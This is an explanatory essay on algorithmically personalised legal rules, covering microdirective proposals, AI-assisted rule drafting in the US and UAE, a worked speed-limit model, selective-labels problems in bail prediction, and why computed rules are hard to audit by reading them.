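# Personalised legal rules written by algorithms, and how to audit and correct them when they are too complex to understand

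## What a personalised legal rule is, and how far governments have come

A personalised legal rule is a duty, permission, entitlement or penalty whose content a government computes from data about the individual it applies to. For example, two drivers on the same road could have different speed limits because one has a safer record, and two people who park illegally in the same spot could owe different fines because one earns more. Legal scholars began to develop the idea in detail in the 2010s, when large stores of personal data, and programs that make predictions from them, made it look feasible. Most such rules are still proposals. Governments have meanwhile started using AI for other legal work, including drafting ordinary laws and regulations, which is easily confused with personalising rules.

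### General rules and standards

Lawmakers have traditionally written laws as either general rules or standards. A general rule fixes the result in advance, in the same words for everyone in a broad class. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit, where the car's speed alone determines whether the driver has broken the law. A standard states an aim, such as "drive reasonably", and leaves a judge to decide afterwards what the aim required.

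A general rule is easy to announce and follow, but it suits many of the people it covers poorly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is too low for an experienced driver on a dry, empty road at noon and too high for a novice on the same road in freezing rain. The rule's purpose can also be unclear. *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (Casey and Niblett, 2019) points out that a legislature can set that limit without deciding whether it wants fewer accidents, quicker journeys or less pollution.

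Under a standard, a judge can take the rain and the driver's experience into account, but only after the event, so the driver has to guess beforehand what will count as careful enough. Two judges may disagree about the same facts, and a judge who knows that a crash followed may see carelessness that nobody would have seen beforehand. Drivers in Montana faced this uncertainty in the 1990s, when the state replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Much litigation followed, according to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what it required.

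### The microdirective

In an earlier paper, *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), Casey and Niblett argued that technology would make this choice unnecessary. They proposed a new form of law, the microdirective, which they said would offer the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. The legislature enacts only a general aim, which reads like a standard. A program then uses data to turn that aim into a specific instruction for one person in one situation, and delivers it when the person needs it. For example, a dashboard would show a driver a personal speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour, then a lower one a minute later when it starts to rain.

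Casey and Niblett treat the microdirective as the extreme, idealised case of a personalised rule, and they offer the smart traffic light as an early version of it. A yield sign works like a standard and a stop sign like a clumsy rule. A smart light does better than both because it responds to traffic patterns, the weather, the time of day and the distance between vehicles. Its full instructions would be a long list of conditions that no driver could follow, so the driver sees only red or green. The light is about halfway to a personalised rule, because it adapts to the circumstances but uses no facts about the driver, and so would treat any two people at the junction alike.

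### Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposal

Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Ariel Porat, the president of Tel Aviv University, argue for fully personalised law in their book *Personalized Law: Different Rules for Different People*. In *What Is Personalized Law?* (2022), a short summary of the book, Ben-Shahar argues that medicine and teaching work better when they are adjusted to the person, and that law could too. The adjustment could be rough, with each person given a high, medium or low minimum age for buying alcohol, or very fine, with a separate command for each individual.

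In road safety, the most familiar application, an inexperienced driver in an unknown city in the rain would have a lower speed limit than a safe driver on a familiar route in sunshine. In consumer law, people who are poorer, less educated or more prone to error would have longer to withdraw from a contract. The age at which someone may drive or fly a plane could depend on an individual safety score. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz made an older proposal for people who die without a will. As University of Chicago's *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* describes it, a program would predict from a person's data how they would have wanted to divide their estate, and the law would use that prediction as the default.

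Ben-Shahar defends personalised rules partly on grounds of fairness. He argues that uniform consumer protections mostly benefit educated and affluent people, who know how to use them. He also argues that a good personalised rule would weigh many factors, each only slightly, so that no one is treated merely as a member of a group. This is his answer to the worry that such rules are unequal by design, but it is partly a claim about how the program behaves, which would need testing. His other argument is about results. If the United States has 40,000 road deaths a year and personalised rules cut them by 30 per cent, they would save 12,000 lives a year. The 30 per cent is an assumption that no trial supports.

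Both men would limit the use of personalised rules. Ben-Shahar thinks they are poorly suited to constitutional rights, and to laws on family life, reputation and mental health, where the information is sensitive and hard to verify. He also says a program must not rate people as more dangerous because of past discrimination against them. Porat wants any adoption to be gradual, starting where the data about differences between people are most reliable.

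Critics start with what it would be like to live under such rules. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) imagine people receiving constant personal instructions from a system so complex that even its designers cannot explain it, and facing prosecution for ignoring one. Enforcement would need surveillance everywhere. Penney's empirical work suggests that personalised commands from an authority make people less willing to speak and act freely. Penney and Schneier would limit such systems to low-risk administration. Like other critics, they also worry about whether law that nobody can read in advance is still law.

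### Models, training data and predictions

The program behind a personalised rule is usually a model, a statistical program that developers have trained on past cases. To build one for crash risk, they might collect records of a million car journeys. Each record holds some facts known at the start (the driver's years of experience, the weather, the type of road) and whether the car crashed. These records are the training data. Training begins with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. A computer runs the formula on the records, compares its output with what happened, and changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. The finished formula is the model, and its output for a new journey is a prediction, such as a crash risk of 1 in 50,000 at 55 miles per hour.

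A prediction of this kind describes how similar journeys went, and the driver will almost certainly arrive safely whatever the number is. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much before the prediction can become a rule. The model also reproduces any faults in the records it is built from. In Casey and Niblett's example of bail, data on who committed a crime after release partly reflect where the police were looking.

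Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) explains that this matters for lawyers because statistically likely text tends to sound plausible whether or not it is accurate. Chance also plays a part, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. Ascher acknowledges that some of these faults may fade as the technology improves.

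### Three uses of computers in law

Under a personalised rule, the law itself differs from person to person. A few governments have simple ones. Finland sets traffic fines according to the offender's daily disposable income, and Idaho has computed individual budgets for the care of disabled adults. The Finnish fine is about as simple as a personalised rule can be, since anyone who knows the formula and the offender's income can recalculate it.

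Some automated decisions apply a general rule rather than a personalised one. A speed camera detects a breach and issues a citation to the car's owner, but the limit is the same for everybody and is posted by the road. Breathalysers also enforce a rule that anyone can read. Mistakes in these cases tend to lie in the device or in the facts, and they can be hard to expose. Penney and Schneier describe defendants who fought for years to see the software inside a breathalyser.

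AI can also help write general rules. Once a legislature or agency adopts the text, it binds everyone in the same words, as it would if a person had written it. Much of the government activity in 2025 and 2026 is of this kind.

No government appears to run microdirectives in the full sense as of December 2026, though a small or little-publicised scheme could exist. Penney and Schneier count the takedown notice under US copyright law as a present-day example. Automated programs scan the internet and send vast numbers of these notices, each telling a particular recipient to remove particular material or show that it is lawful. But the senders are typically copyright holders and their agents, and the law behind the notices is the same for everyone. Personalised speed limits are still a research topic. *Recommendation of Adaptive Safe Speed Limits for Different Driver Profiles* (2025), an engineering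 paper, notes that current limits don't account for individual skill and proposes a system that would profile a driver's style and recommend a limit to match. A true microdirective would have to be both personal and continually adjusted. Finland's fines are personal but follow a fixed formula, while smart traffic lights adjust by the second but use no information about the driver.

### AI drafting in the United States

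The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to draft regulations. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 of its staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, ProPublica reported the following month. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to notes of the meeting. In the December demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one staff member recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the part that would have become law. Another said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

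Some of this may be salesmanship, as two senior technology officials suggested to ProPublica. But Ascher notes that the Treasury, too, has reported a tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, and that several agencies are building tools to sort public comments on proposed rules.

It is hard to tell how much AI-drafted regulation is now in force. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific regulations and that readers cannot reliably detect it. Anyone who wanted to challenge a rule for using AI, she writes, would therefore not know which one to challenge. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions that relied on AI,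 according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

In Congress, the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, now receives drafts that congressional staff and outside groups have written with Claude or ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Politico investigation, reports that the office spends more time repairing these drafts than it would need to write the bills from scratch. This claim has been widely repeated as the view of the office's lawyers, but it comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology, and no published measurement supports it. The office's own figures show that it was already stretched. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the number that members introduced. It has 59 per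 cent more lawyers than in the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent over the same period, and 58 per cent of its lawyers have less than ten years' service.

The claim is still believable, because checking a draft can be harder than writing one. Ascher proposes that agencies should not use a language model where verifying its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a regulation is consistent with one court decision, but would have to repeat the research to verify a model's answer that the regulation is consistent with every relevant decision.

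### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates plans to go further than drafting tools. In April 2025 it announced a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" and a new office to run it. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) lists aims that include cutting the time needed to make a law from months to weeks, simulating a law's effects before it is issued, and connecting laws directly to government databases so that compliance becomes automatic. Human legislators would still approve and issue every law. A government white paper followed in January 2026. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* reports that the white paper describes a "digital twin" of the country's whole legal system, a live, machine-readable copy that would help officials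 find gaps and conflicts between laws.

As of November 2026 the system was still under development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the cabinet, said that month that the government hoped to release it in 2027 and to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent, with specialists reviewing the drafts. In the same speech, reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), she said that if an AI agent processes and issues a trade licence, for example, the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased result.

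In December the government issued a decree-law on such uses. It lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions but not to replace an authority's own discretion, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). The level of human review must match the risk, and an authority must tell a person when AI plays a substantial part in a decision that has legal effect on them. The decree-law excludes systems that only generate content or offer suggestions and cannot act on their own, so a simple drafting assistant would seem to be exempt. None of these plans, as described, would give individual residents their own version of a law, but the link to government databases would supply some of the infrastructure that a personalised rule needs.

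### A rule with no text to read

All these drafting projects depend on a person who reads the draft. The House lawyer may lose a day to a badly written bill, but the text is there to read, and a careful reader can find the clause that contains an error and strike it out.

A personalised rule produced by a large model offers that reader very little. The statute may contain only a sentence stating its purpose. The instructions people have to obey come from a formula with perhaps millions of adjusted numbers, and they may change whenever the data do. Penney and Schneier advise that a system too complex to explain should perhaps not be used in law at all. Casey and Niblett reply that human judges are harder to inspect than any program, and that officials can check a model by studying its results, as scholars already do with judges. Whichever view is right, somebody has to find and repair the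 model's errors, and this is difficult. Suppose the program gives drivers with a certain medical condition a limit ten miles per hour too high. No clause contains the mistake, and each of those drivers sees only a number on a dashboard.

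## Turning a legal aim and personal data into a rule

Producing a personalised rule takes five steps. Lawmakers state the objective, a measurable goal for the rule, with a weight for each competing aim. Analysts choose and clean the data. They then estimate how each person's outcome would change under different versions of the rule, such as a limit of 80 or 100 kilometres per hour. For each person, a computer picks the version with the best estimated result, and the government sends it in a form that the person can obey. Every step involves choices that affect the result, though in theory only the first is political.

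### The objective and its weights

A speed limit serves several conflicting aims. Casey and Niblett point out that a program built only to minimise accidents would set every limit at zero. Lawmakers therefore have to include travel time, fuel and pollution too, and decide in advance on a number for how much each one counts. With an ordinary speed limit, they can leave these judgements unstated.

Better data would not determine how much weight each goal should get. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, give the example of raising a speed limit from 65 to 70 miles per hour. Analysts can estimate the effect on traffic, fuel use and safety, but they cannot work out from the data how much saved travel time would justify one more death. They cannot even work out whether shorter journeys are good, since a society that wanted less sprawl and more walking might prefer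 driving to be slow.

Fairness raises the same difficulty. Richer people tend to own cars with better brakes, so a speed limit that took brakes into account would let them drive faster on public roads. Leaving brakes out would make the limit match crash risk less closely. A rule is accurate only relative to its objective, and lawmakers can include equality in that objective, so Casey and Niblett think it is wrong to call this a trade-off between accuracy and equality.

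People can agree on the aim of a law more easily in some areas than in others. In most US jurisdictions, a judge deciding bail must weigh the harm of jailing the defendant against the chance that the defendant will flee or commit a new offence, and researchers can measure much of that. In sentencing, one lawmaker may want to deter crime and another to give offenders what they deserve, and each aim makes different facts about the offender relevant. Casey and Niblett expect such disagreement over aims to be the biggest obstacle to personalised law.

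Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, rejects Ben-Shahar and Porat's claim that personalisation is a precision tool for any goal a lawmaker has. He thinks it fits best with welfarism, the view that a law is good to the extent that it makes people's lives go better. The usual method of calculating personalised rules gives his view some support, because it adds up gains and losses. What an offender deserves is hard to express as a sum.

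Even an agreed legal aim leaves room for interpretation when somebody turns it into code. In an experiment that Robohub reported in 2013, 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce ordinary speed limits. All had the same data on the car's speed and the limit, but their programs issued different numbers of tickets. The researchers attributed this to assumptions the programmers had to make. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a driver who stays over the limit for ten minutes has committed one offence or several.

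### A worked speed limit

The following toy example uses invented numbers. Suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth 20 euros. A car travelling at v kilometres per hour takes 1/v hours to cover a kilometre, so the time costs 20/v euros. Suppose also that the expected cost of accidents per kilometre is b·v², where b is higher for riskier drivers. Then:

cost per km = 20/v + b·v²

Driving faster shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest at the speed where going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it added in accidents. In calculus terms, that is where 20/v² = 2bv, which gives:

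best speed = (20/2b)^(1/3)

An ordinary driver with b = 0.00001 gets a limit of 100 km/h. At that speed each kilometre costs 20 cents in time and 10 cents in accidents. A driver with twice the risk gets about 79 km/h, and a driver with half the risk gets about 126.

So far the formula has weighted a euro of accident cost and a euro of lost time equally. A legislature that cares more about safety could multiply the accident part by a weight, w. The best speed is then (20/(2wb))^(1/3). Because w and b appear only as a product, doubling the weight lowers a driver's limit by the same amount as doubling that driver's risk.

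| Driver | Limit with normal weight on accidents | Limit with double weight |
|---|---|---|
| Half the ordinary risk | 126 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Ordinary risk | 100 km/h | 79 km/h |
| Twice the ordinary risk | 79 km/h | 63 km/h |

Analysts can estimate b from crash records, at least roughly. No record contains w, because it expresses how much the legislature is willing to slow people down to prevent accidents. That is a political choice, and it affects the limits as strongly as anything in a driver's history. A driver with a limit of 79 cannot tell from the number alone whether it results from a bad driving record or from the legislature's caution.

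Valuing time at 20 euros involves a similar choice. An analyst who valued time by earnings might use 40 euros for a well-paid driver. This would raise the driver's limit from 100 to 126, the same increase as if the driver had become twice as safe.

The toy example also shows that the gain from personalising can be small. If the three kinds of driver are equally common, the best single limit is about 95 km/h, and the average cost is 31.6 cents per kilometre. Personal limits reduce this to 30.5 cents, a saving of about 3 per cent, and accident costs fall by the same proportion. The saving is small because the total cost changes slowly near its lowest point, so a limit that is somewhat wrong for a driver adds little to it. Other numbers would give other results, and this example does not disprove the 30 per cent cut in road deaths that Ben-Shahar assumed. But large differences between drivers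 do not guarantee a large gain.

### The general formula and the data it needs

In the toy, the accident formula was known from the start. In practice analysts have to estimate it. Call a person's recorded traits x and a possible rule r. The estimated welfare of giving that rule to that person is:

W(x, r) = w₁·Y₁(x, r) + w₂·Y₂(x, r) + …

Y₁(x, r) is the model's estimate of the first outcome, say travel time, for a person with traits x under rule r. Its weight, w₁, is negative if lawmakers want less of that outcome. Each aim has its own term. For each person, the computer calculates W for every permitted rule and assigns the rule with the highest W.

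It cannot always treat people one at a time. If individual caps on care spending have to fit within one budget, for example, more for one person means less for another. The computer then has to compare whole assignments, meaning schemes that give a rule to every combination of traits. From the permitted assignments it chooses the assignment a with the highest average over the n people in the data:

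(1/n) × [W(x₁, a(x₁)) + W(x₂, a(x₂)) + … + W(xₙ, a(xₙ))]

This still leaves out interactions between drivers. Cars with limits of 79 and 126 may have to share a lane, and the overtaking could cause crashes that neither driver's record would predict. When one person's rule affects another's outcome, each driver's W also depends on everyone else's limit and is much harder to estimate.

The choice of data depends on the objective. Casey and Niblett suggest surveys if the law is meant to match people's expectations, past decisions if it is meant to imitate officials, and records of consequences if it is meant to reduce harm. Analysts should also ask who collected the data and why. Police records omit many minor crashes, and a driver who has moved house may appear as two people, with the driving history split between them. Cleaning the data fixes some of these problems but can introduce new errors.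 For example, if an analyst deletes every incomplete record, the deleted records may belong mostly to one kind of driver. Faulty records contributed to the problems with Idaho's care budgets.

Applying the formula also requires data that ordinary records rarely contain. It compares what would happen to the same kind of person under different rules, so the data must include similar people who were under different rules for reasons unconnected with the outcome. Drivers choose to go at 120 on a straight, dry motorway and at 50 on a narrow lane, so a model trained on their journeys could easily predict that driving fast is safe. An analyst can allow for the road and the weather if the records include them, but not for anything unrecorded, such as how tired the driver was. Because some drivers ignore limits, the effect of driving at a given speed also differs from the effect of setting that speed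 as the limit. The most reliable remedy is an experiment that varies the limit slightly at random and records what happens.

### The bail study and missing outcomes

Bail shows how serious this gap in the data can be. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained, mainly on New York records, to predict what defendants would do if a judge released them before trial. In simulations, jailing those with the highest predicted risk could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Casey and Niblett, who use the study as their main example, stress that it also found smaller racial disparities, although the model was not built to reduce them.

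Records show whether released defendants fled or committed crimes, but nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released. Analysts cannot assume that the two groups were alike. Suppose a judge releases a young man because his family has come to court and seems likely to keep an eye on him, and detains another man of the same age and with the same criminal record who is alone. If the data do not include family attendance, a model trained on the released man would give the detained man the same low risk, and might be badly wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that it makes models hard to evaluate because the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

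Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants of a similar mix, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record, so the researchers can have the model pick the ten riskiest of them to jail. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers didn't have to guess any unseen outcomes. The method can't test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judges, because if every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the records give no direct evidence about whether releasing such people would be safe.

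The simulation also assumed that the judges and the model were pursuing the same goal. The study acknowledges that a seemingly bad decision may reflect a different goal. A judge may fully understand the risk a defendant poses and still release her so that she can keep her job.

Later work has tried to fill in the missing outcomes, and has given reasons to doubt that courts would achieve gains like those in the simulation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses cases on which experts consistently agree. If almost every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, their agreement can stand in for the outcome that nobody saw. This helps if the agreement reflects real knowledge, but the model will also learn any prejudice the judges share.

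The effect of a prediction also depends on how judges use it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants, and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones. The experiment did not test the New York model, but its results suggest that accurate scores alone would not guarantee a fairer system.

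The tools that courts buy are not necessarily as good as those researchers build. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

Today's AI models, though much stronger than those of 2018, would face the same gap if trained on the same records, because the records lack the missing facts. A personalised rule could widen the gap. The bail study depended on judges disagreeing, and Casey and Niblett warn that a computed rule may remove that disagreement, and with it any new information about the people it detains. They suggest that the program may need some artificial randomness to keep learning. For speed limits, this could mean raising or lowering the limit by a few kilometres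 per hour. For bail, it would be a lot to ask of a court, because it would mean releasing some people whom the model rates as dangerous or jailing some whom it rates as safe.

### Copying past judges

Lawmakers who cannot agree on how to weight a law's goals can instead train a model to predict what judges would decide, and make its prediction the rule. Casey and Niblett give the example of the line between an employee and an independent contractor. A legislature would struggle to say how much tax revenue, unemployment and fairness should each count in drawing that line. But courts have drawn it many times, and a model can learn the pattern from their decisions. The lawmakers then have to agree only that judges have generally drawn it well and that consistency matters.

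Such a model can make better decisions than the judges it copies. In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' bail decisions, and it did better than the judges themselves. They concluded that judges seemed to treat noise as useful information. A judge's mood or a defendant's appearance may sway one decision, but much of this cancels out when a model is trained on thousands of them. Still, a model trained on decisions can only make existing practice more consistent, while one trained on outcomes may reveal that something judges have always relied on makes no difference.

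Casey and Niblett see four weaknesses in copying past decisions. It does not suit an area where the law's aim is shifting, because the old decisions served the old aim. (Judgments about travelling salesmen may be a poor guide to delivery riders who find work through an app.) It removes the quirks of individual judges but preserves any bias that most of them share. If the model replaces the judges, few or no new cases arrive, so the law stops developing. And rarely litigated areas have too few decisions to cover the situations that may come up.

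Copying judges' decisions also raises a problem in close cases. Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of judges would hold a defendant liable. A rule that declares everyone in that position liable turns a 60 per cent chance of losing into a certainty, which changes what risks people will take and what settlements they will accept. Awarding 60 per cent of the damages would keep the defendant's expected loss roughly the same, but it would be a dramatic change in legal doctrine. Optimising outcomes avoids this problem but requires the weights and outcome data that copying does not need.

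### Sending the rule

However the computer arrives at a rule, the person bound by it needs a simple instruction, such as the red or green of a smart traffic light. Barry and colleagues imagine a car that works out its speed limit from seventeen variables, including the weather, its brakes, the driver's reaction times and the density of animals in the area, and displays a single number. A usable display would probably round that number and hold it steady for a while, so the limit drivers see would differ slightly from the one the computer chose. Tests of the finished rule should therefore use the displayed limit.

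The government must also choose when to send the instruction. It could do so as soon as the instruction is known, when it becomes relevant, when the person asks for it, or even after the person has acted. Casey and Niblett propose the last option for areas such as tax, where people search published rules for loopholes. The government would commit itself to the rule in advance but keep the content hidden until the taxpayer had acted. Officials could not then change the rule to punish someone they disliked, and taxpayers could not arrange their affairs around its wording. But taxpayers would face the uncertainty of a standard, and Casey and Niblett accept that this makes sense only where evasion is the greater worry. Taxpayers would also no longer know beforehand what to do, which is what made the microdirective attractive.

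### How people change their behaviour to get a better rule

Hiding the rule is a response to a wider problem, which is that some people will change their data if they know it affects their rule. Barry and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has a bad liver and lives under a health system that can measure everybody's health perfectly and moves the sickest patients up the queue. Bob realises that he can move up the transplant queue by drinking a bottle of champagne to make his liver worse. If he values the better place more than he minds the damage, he gains and everyone else in the queue loses. A cruder rule that treated patients in the order they applied would give him no reason to drink.

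Unlike Bob, who really does become sicker, other people only need to look different. In another of their examples, a public health programme pays for a better and more expensive artificial joint only if the patient leads an active life. Patients with sore knees then have a reason to appear active by posting pictures from mountain tops and jogging past the hospital every morning. Existing law has this problem too, as some students pretend to be disabled to get extra time in exams.

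Personalisation can strengthen the temptation to fake traits, because it creates more versions of a rule and a small change in someone's apparent traits can get them a better one. But a sophisticated system might also be better at detecting pretence, so Barry and colleagues allow that the total amount of false signalling could rise or fall. Even if the system detects every false signal, the effort people put into sending them is wasted.

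Sometimes people's efforts to qualify for a better rule could do more harm than personalising does good. Suppose a piano teacher will give a 50-dollar lesson only if she keeps at least 35 dollars. At a tax rate of 40 per cent she would keep 30, so she doesn't teach and the government collects nothing. At a personal rate of 20 per cent she would keep 40 dollars, the government would collect 10, and her pupil would get a lesson. But once lower rates go to people who work less when taxes rise, everyone has a reason to act like one of them, and some will turn down work they would gladly have done in the hope of a lower rate later.

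In the toy speed-limit example, if a driver with twice the ordinary risk passes as ordinary, their limit rises from 79 to 100 km/h and their accident costs rise from about 12.6 to 20 cents per kilometre. Deception also makes the data less reliable for everyone else, because the model learned what a trait meant when nobody had a reason to fake it. Jogging, for example, is a much weaker sign of an active life once it helps people get a better knee.

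Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misrepresenting themselves or by changing their behaviour to get better treatment. Barry and colleagues think personalised law will rarely meet that condition, though they still expect it to be useful. Designers can make manipulation harder by choosing traits that are difficult to fake and by checking what people report about themselves. Keeping the rule's details secret also helps, but a democratic public may reasonably want to see them.

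Some reactions are beneficial. Casey and Niblett imagine traffic rules that reward safer driving with open lanes or green lights, and a driver who slows down to earn the reward does what the lawmakers wanted. A useful test for each trait in the model is whether the public would be better off if everyone tried to acquire it, as it would be with careful driving but not with a damaged liver.

### Aims that change along the way

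All five steps assume that lawmakers can say what they want before the work begins. Klass (2022) argues in *Tailoring ex Machina* that they usually can't. As he describes Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposal, legislators would fix a law's goals and their relative weights, then hand the matter over to computer scientists, data managers and statisticians. Klass thinks legislators are unlikely to have the foresight this requires. People who reason well about a practical problem revise, add to and sometimes abandon their goals as they see what achieving them would involve.

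This could happen with speed limits. Suppose the legislature picks its weights, the analysts run the model, and many of the drivers held to 79 km/h turn out to be nurses going home tired from night shifts. The legislators may feel that a hospital town should not treat its nurses this way, or they may decide that tired drivers should be slowed down. Either way, they had no view on the matter until they saw the result. Cox (2026) raises a similar worry about machine judges. Building one usually means "hardwiring objectives", and where people are unsure which values the law should serve, this undermines the argument that machines would make better decisions.

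*The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands* (Ben-Shahar, 2026) examines whether lawmakers can quantify a rule's objectives in advance, and whether doing so is desirable.

The best reply to Klass is that the handover can happen more than once. Analysts can run the calculation with several sets of weights and show the legislators who would get which limit under each. The legislators can then change their minds and ask for another run, settling the weights only for the version they enact. Seeing the results for the nurses might teach them more about their own aims than debating the words "drive reasonably" would. Casey and Niblett, who wrote before Klass, also point out that every lawmaker and judge already makes implicit judgements about a law's purpose. They suggest that if nobody can identify the purpose, one might ask whether the law is legitimate at all.

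Brennan-Marquez and Chiao (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, go further and treat disagreement about ends as a reason to use machines. When judges disagree about what a law is for, the outcome of a case depends on who hears it. A single program would at least treat like cases alike. But this does not resolve Klass's objection, because a program can consistently pursue an aim that its makers would have dropped on reflection.

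Repeated runs help less once the law is in force. Under a standard, a judge hearing one nurse's case can immediately act on a consideration that nobody had thought of. A program with fixed weights will keep producing the same limits until somebody notices the problem and the legislature finds time to revise the law. Klass's objection is therefore strong against a scheme that sets the weights once, but weaker against one in which the law sets a date for the legislature to review them.

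## Why a computed rule can become too complex to check by reading it

Lawmakers begin reviewing an ordinary statute by reading it. The closest thing to a text in a computed rule is the model, and they may learn little from reading it. There are several reasons for this, some of which a government can remove and others it has to work around.

### Where the complexity comes from

The most obvious source of complexity is the number of conditions. A speed limit that depends on twenty facts about the driver, the car and the road takes longer to check than one that depends on two. But a patient reviewer can still check a long list if each condition makes sense on its own.

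When conditions interact, a reviewer can't check them one at a time. Suppose rain lowers the speed limit by 10 km/h for most drivers, by 30 for drivers with worn tyres, and by nothing for drivers with worn tyres on a newly surfaced road. A reviewer who approves "rain lowers the limit by 10" has approved a statement that is true for only some drivers. To know how rain affects the limit, the reviewer has to look at every condition it combines with.

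A condition can also be easy to read but have no stated reason. A model might lower the limit for people who buy fuel late at night because they crashed more often in its records. These drivers may be tired shift workers, or one chain of filling stations may have supplied bad data. Casey and Niblett quote Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who think the value of machine learning lies largely in "finding patterns that go well beyond human intuition". Officials should therefore be careful about removing a connection only because it looks wrong, since it may be a discovery they wanted from the model. But reviewers cannot tell just by looking at the connection whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

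Constant updating makes a rule harder to check mainly when it changes the formula. If it starts to rain, the facts change but the formula stays the same, and a reviewer who has checked the formula has already checked how it treats wet roads. If analysts retrain the model on new records, the formula itself changes and the old review may no longer apply.

Several computed rules can also apply to the same person, and they may conflict even if each is sensible by itself. For example, one program might limit a home-care worker to 79 km/h while another, trained on the records of faster colleagues, requires more client visits per shift than she can make at that speed. Penney and Schneier fear that such rules would form an ever-growing body of law, and that a defendant could never find and understand all the ones relevant to the case.

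A simple display can hide a rule's complexity, changes and faults. A smart traffic light would look the same to drivers whether its program had four conditions or four thousand. It would also look the same if engineers had replaced the program overnight, or if the program had a fault that affected only cyclists in fog. A simple signal is easy to obey, but it is no evidence that the rule behind it is simple.

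### Counting the profiles

Suppose a speed limit depends on interactions among twenty yes-or-no traits, such as whether the driver is a novice and whether it is raining. Each trait doubles the number of possible profiles, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576. A reviewer who spent one minute on each profile would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years at 2,000 working hours a year. A model retrained every week would have gone through some 450 versions by then. With thirty traits, there would be about 1.07 billion profiles, and the review would take almost 9,000 years.

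With a points table, the reviewer does not have to check every profile. Each trait adds a fixed amount to the limit or subtracts one, regardless of the other traits. The twenty amounts and the starting limit therefore determine the limit for all 1,048,576 profiles, and the reviewer can check these 21 numbers in a morning. If the limit is too generous for drivers with a certain medical condition, the error is in the row for that condition.

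Allowing interactions makes the table longer. If any two traits can have a joint effect, the table needs an extra row for each pair, and so on:

| What the rule allows | Numbers to check with 20 traits | With 30 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Each trait has a fixed effect | 21 | 31 |
| Pairs of traits can also interact | 211 | 466 |
| Groups of three can also interact | 1,351 | 4,526 |
| Any combination can interact | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

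In the last row, the table is as long as the list of profiles, so reading it saves no work. A careful official could still check the 211 numbers in half a day, though it is harder to judge whether a joint effect is reasonable than to judge a single effect.

An opaque model may store far fewer numbers than there are profiles, so a reviewer could in principle read them all, but they don't correspond to traits or combinations of traits. A neural network, the most common kind of opaque model, multiplies the facts by stored numbers, adds up the products, sets negative totals to zero, and repeats these steps on the results in further layers. A number in the third layer may contribute a little to almost everybody's limit, and nobody can say whether 0.37 is the right value for it. The reviewer can therefore judge only the million results.

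A computer can list a million results quickly, but somebody still has to decide whether each limit, such as 79 km/h, is right for its profile. The computer can do more of the checking if officials state a property that should hold for all profiles, for example that worse brakes never raise a driver's limit. With twenty or thirty traits, it can test every case. With a hundred traits, testing every case at a billion profiles a second would take about 40 trillion years.

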